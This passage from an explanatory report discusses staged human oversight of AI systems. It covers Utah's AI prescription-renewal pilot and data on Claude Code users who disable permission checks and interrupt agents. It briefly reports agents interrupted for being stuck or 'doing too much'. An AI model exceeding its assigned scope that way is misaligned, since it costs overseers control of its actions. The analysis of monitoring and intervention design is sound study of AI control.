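Utah also planned its pilot in stages. According to Healthesystems' description of the contract, a physician reviews the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards, and then reviews become monthly. Fierce Healthcare later reported that physicians check only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be a considerably weaker test.

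If 250 renewals produced no errors, the rule of three would put the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate at about 1.2%. But the pilot covers 191 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would provide little more than one case per drug on average. The first phase can therefore reveal a system that performs badly in general, but it can't show that the system is safe for any particular drug.

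Utah has been cautious in practice. When the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's suspension in April, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, have since come off the list because of safety concerns, even though the head of Utah's AI office considers the system overly cautious so far. A system can refuse too many routine renewals and still be unsafe for one drug. Removing those drugs also let the rest of the pilot continue.

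### How experienced programmers loosen supervision

Users of Claude Code have been loosening their own supervision without a plan like this. As they gain experience, they turn on full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told the software to stop prompting them about commands.

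Some evidence suggests that this has worked for programmers. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The model and the product also improved over those months, so the looser supervision may not have contributed to the better results.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of close supervision than it appears. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also get more work out of each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that an expert's prompt set off about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice's. If long-time users resemble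 those experts, interruptions would have fallen from about 1 per 100 actions to 0.75. This comparison is rough because the study rated people's knowledge of the task, not their time with the product.

Expertise seems to help when something goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic could verify that 15% of those with expert users still ended in success, compared with 4% of those with novices. The retailer should therefore give its sample checks to people who know the work well rather than whoever has time.

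Anthropic advises regulators against requiring human approval of every action, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather they ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. This approach is reasonable for code and for the retailer's refunds, but not for contracts, where a lawyer has to intervene before the agent accepts anything.
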